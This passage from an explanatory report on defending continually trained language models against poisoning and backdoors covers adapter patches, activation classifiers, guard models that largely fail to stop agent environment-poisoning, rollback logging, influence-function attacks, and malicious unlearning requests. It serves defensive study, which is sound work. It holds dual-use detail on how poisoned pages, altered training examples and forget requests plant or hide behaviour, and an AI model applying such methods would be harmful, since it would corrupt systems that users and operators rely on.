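| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 50.1% |

The patch took less than 20 seconds to build and reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by one to two percentage points. It worked better than clean training, but the attack still succeeded 39% to 50% of the time, which is a reason to delete the adapter. The patch also depends on a difference related to refusals, so it is unlikely to correct a false claim.

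HyperSafe, by Aliev and colleagues, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It generates a small classifier for each fine-tuned model, which uses the model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts, and the system then refuses them. The share of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within one point of the original on average. The tested models had lost some of their safety training through ordinary fine-tuning and had no planted backdoor. Because the classifier checks the prompt, it may miss a malicious instruction that the agent finds on a page while carrying out a harmless request.

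Guard models that watch an agent as it works did little to stop the attacks in Boisvert and colleagues' environment poisoning experiment. The attack on the τ-Bench agent still succeeded every time with either of two guards. On WebArena, one guard lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and the other made no clear difference.

### Logging, tracing and rolling back

To undo an update, the operator needs a record of it. For each version of the weights, the log should include the previous version, the exact text used for training and its sources, the queries that retrieved it, the training settings and the test results. A web address can't replace the saved text, because the page may have changed since.

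Removing a harmful adapter exactly reverses its effect if the base model never changed and no other adapter was trained while it was active. If the system trained a second adapter while the harmful one was active, the second may have learned to rely on it, and the operator has to retrain the second adapter.

For shared weights, the operator can restore an earlier version and train again on the clean pages, but choosing the right version is difficult. In the example with 40 poisoned pages a week and a threshold of 250, the attack first works in week 7. The version from week 6 would pass a test for the behaviour, but it has already been trained on 240 poisoned pages, and ten more would bring the attack back. The operator has to return to the version from before the first poisoned page and repeat the seven weeks of training without the attacker's 280 pages.

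The clean data must also exclude anything derived from the poisoned pages, including the model's rewrites of them, questions generated from them, and sessions in which an agent read them. Text that the model wrote after the poisoned updates is also suspect. Without a log that links each training example to the source text and model version it came from, the operator may reintroduce the poison when replaying supposedly clean data.

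Saving the versions is practical for smaller models. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of weekly versions takes about 830 gigabytes. An exact replay also requires the optimiser's state (the running averages that set the size of each training step), which can take up more space than the weights.

If nobody knows which pages caused a behaviour, influence functions can suggest where to look. They estimate how giving a training example z more weight would change some measure f of the model's behaviour:

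influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient from the example, ∇f is the gradient of the behaviour, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. The formula extends the earlier comparison between the gradients of a document and a question. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) note in *Infusion* that influence functions are often inaccurate for modern neural networks, and they use an approximation because the exact calculation is too large.

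Attackers can use the same method. Rosser and colleagues found the 100 most influential images in a training set of 45,000 and altered them slightly. After retraining, a small image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 37% of test images, up from 10%. Results on small language models were weaker. Altered examples need not contain the behaviour they cause, so searching the training text for the model's false answer could miss them.

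Rosser and colleagues checked their predictions by restoring a late checkpoint and repeating the last part of training with the altered data. An operator can test suspected pages in a similar way, by repeating the training without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. The operator should remove the pages in groups, because if hundreds of them contribute to the same behaviour, removing any one may change nothing.

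### Whether unlearning removes the behaviour

If repeating the training costs too much, an operator can try approximate unlearning. A simple method, gradient ascent, takes steps that increase the loss on the bad text. In the toy example, ten passes of ascent lower the probability of the false year from 0.44 to 0.013, close to where it started. Ten more lower it to about 0.0001, because the method has no stopping rule. The model has then learned to avoid the false year instead of returning to its state before it saw the page.

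The published evidence gives little reason to rely on unlearning. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) concludes that ascent-based unlearning fails. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which leading unlearning methods failed to remove data poisoning. Researchers are still developing methods aimed at backdoors, such as the one in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

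A low attack success rate after unlearning can also mean the behaviour is only hidden and may return, as one of Cui and colleagues' backdoors partly did during later training. To test for this, an operator can train a model on pages containing harmless markers, apply the unlearning method, and then train both this model and one that never saw the markers on a few new marker pages. If the first model learns the marker behaviour faster, the method left part of it in the weights.

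Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's reasoning and answers through malicious requests to forget data. If an operator unlearns every page that someone reports, an attacker could remove accurate information by reporting the pages that contain it. Each unlearning request therefore needs the same checks as a new training page.

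### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, includes a provision on systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This could apply to a system that trains on its own rewrites or recorded sessions.

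A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers poisoned web pages. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The article also requires that a system perform consistently throughout its life and that its instructions for use state its accuracy. An operator that updates the weights every week would therefore have to check that the stated accuracy is still correct.

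The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An assistant that only answers questions about local history would probably not count as high-risk.

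The rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amended paragraph doesn't specify whether a change made by the system's own training counts as a design change.

There is also no official standard yet for judging whether protection against poisoning is good enough. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems covers quality management, and that the others are still in development.
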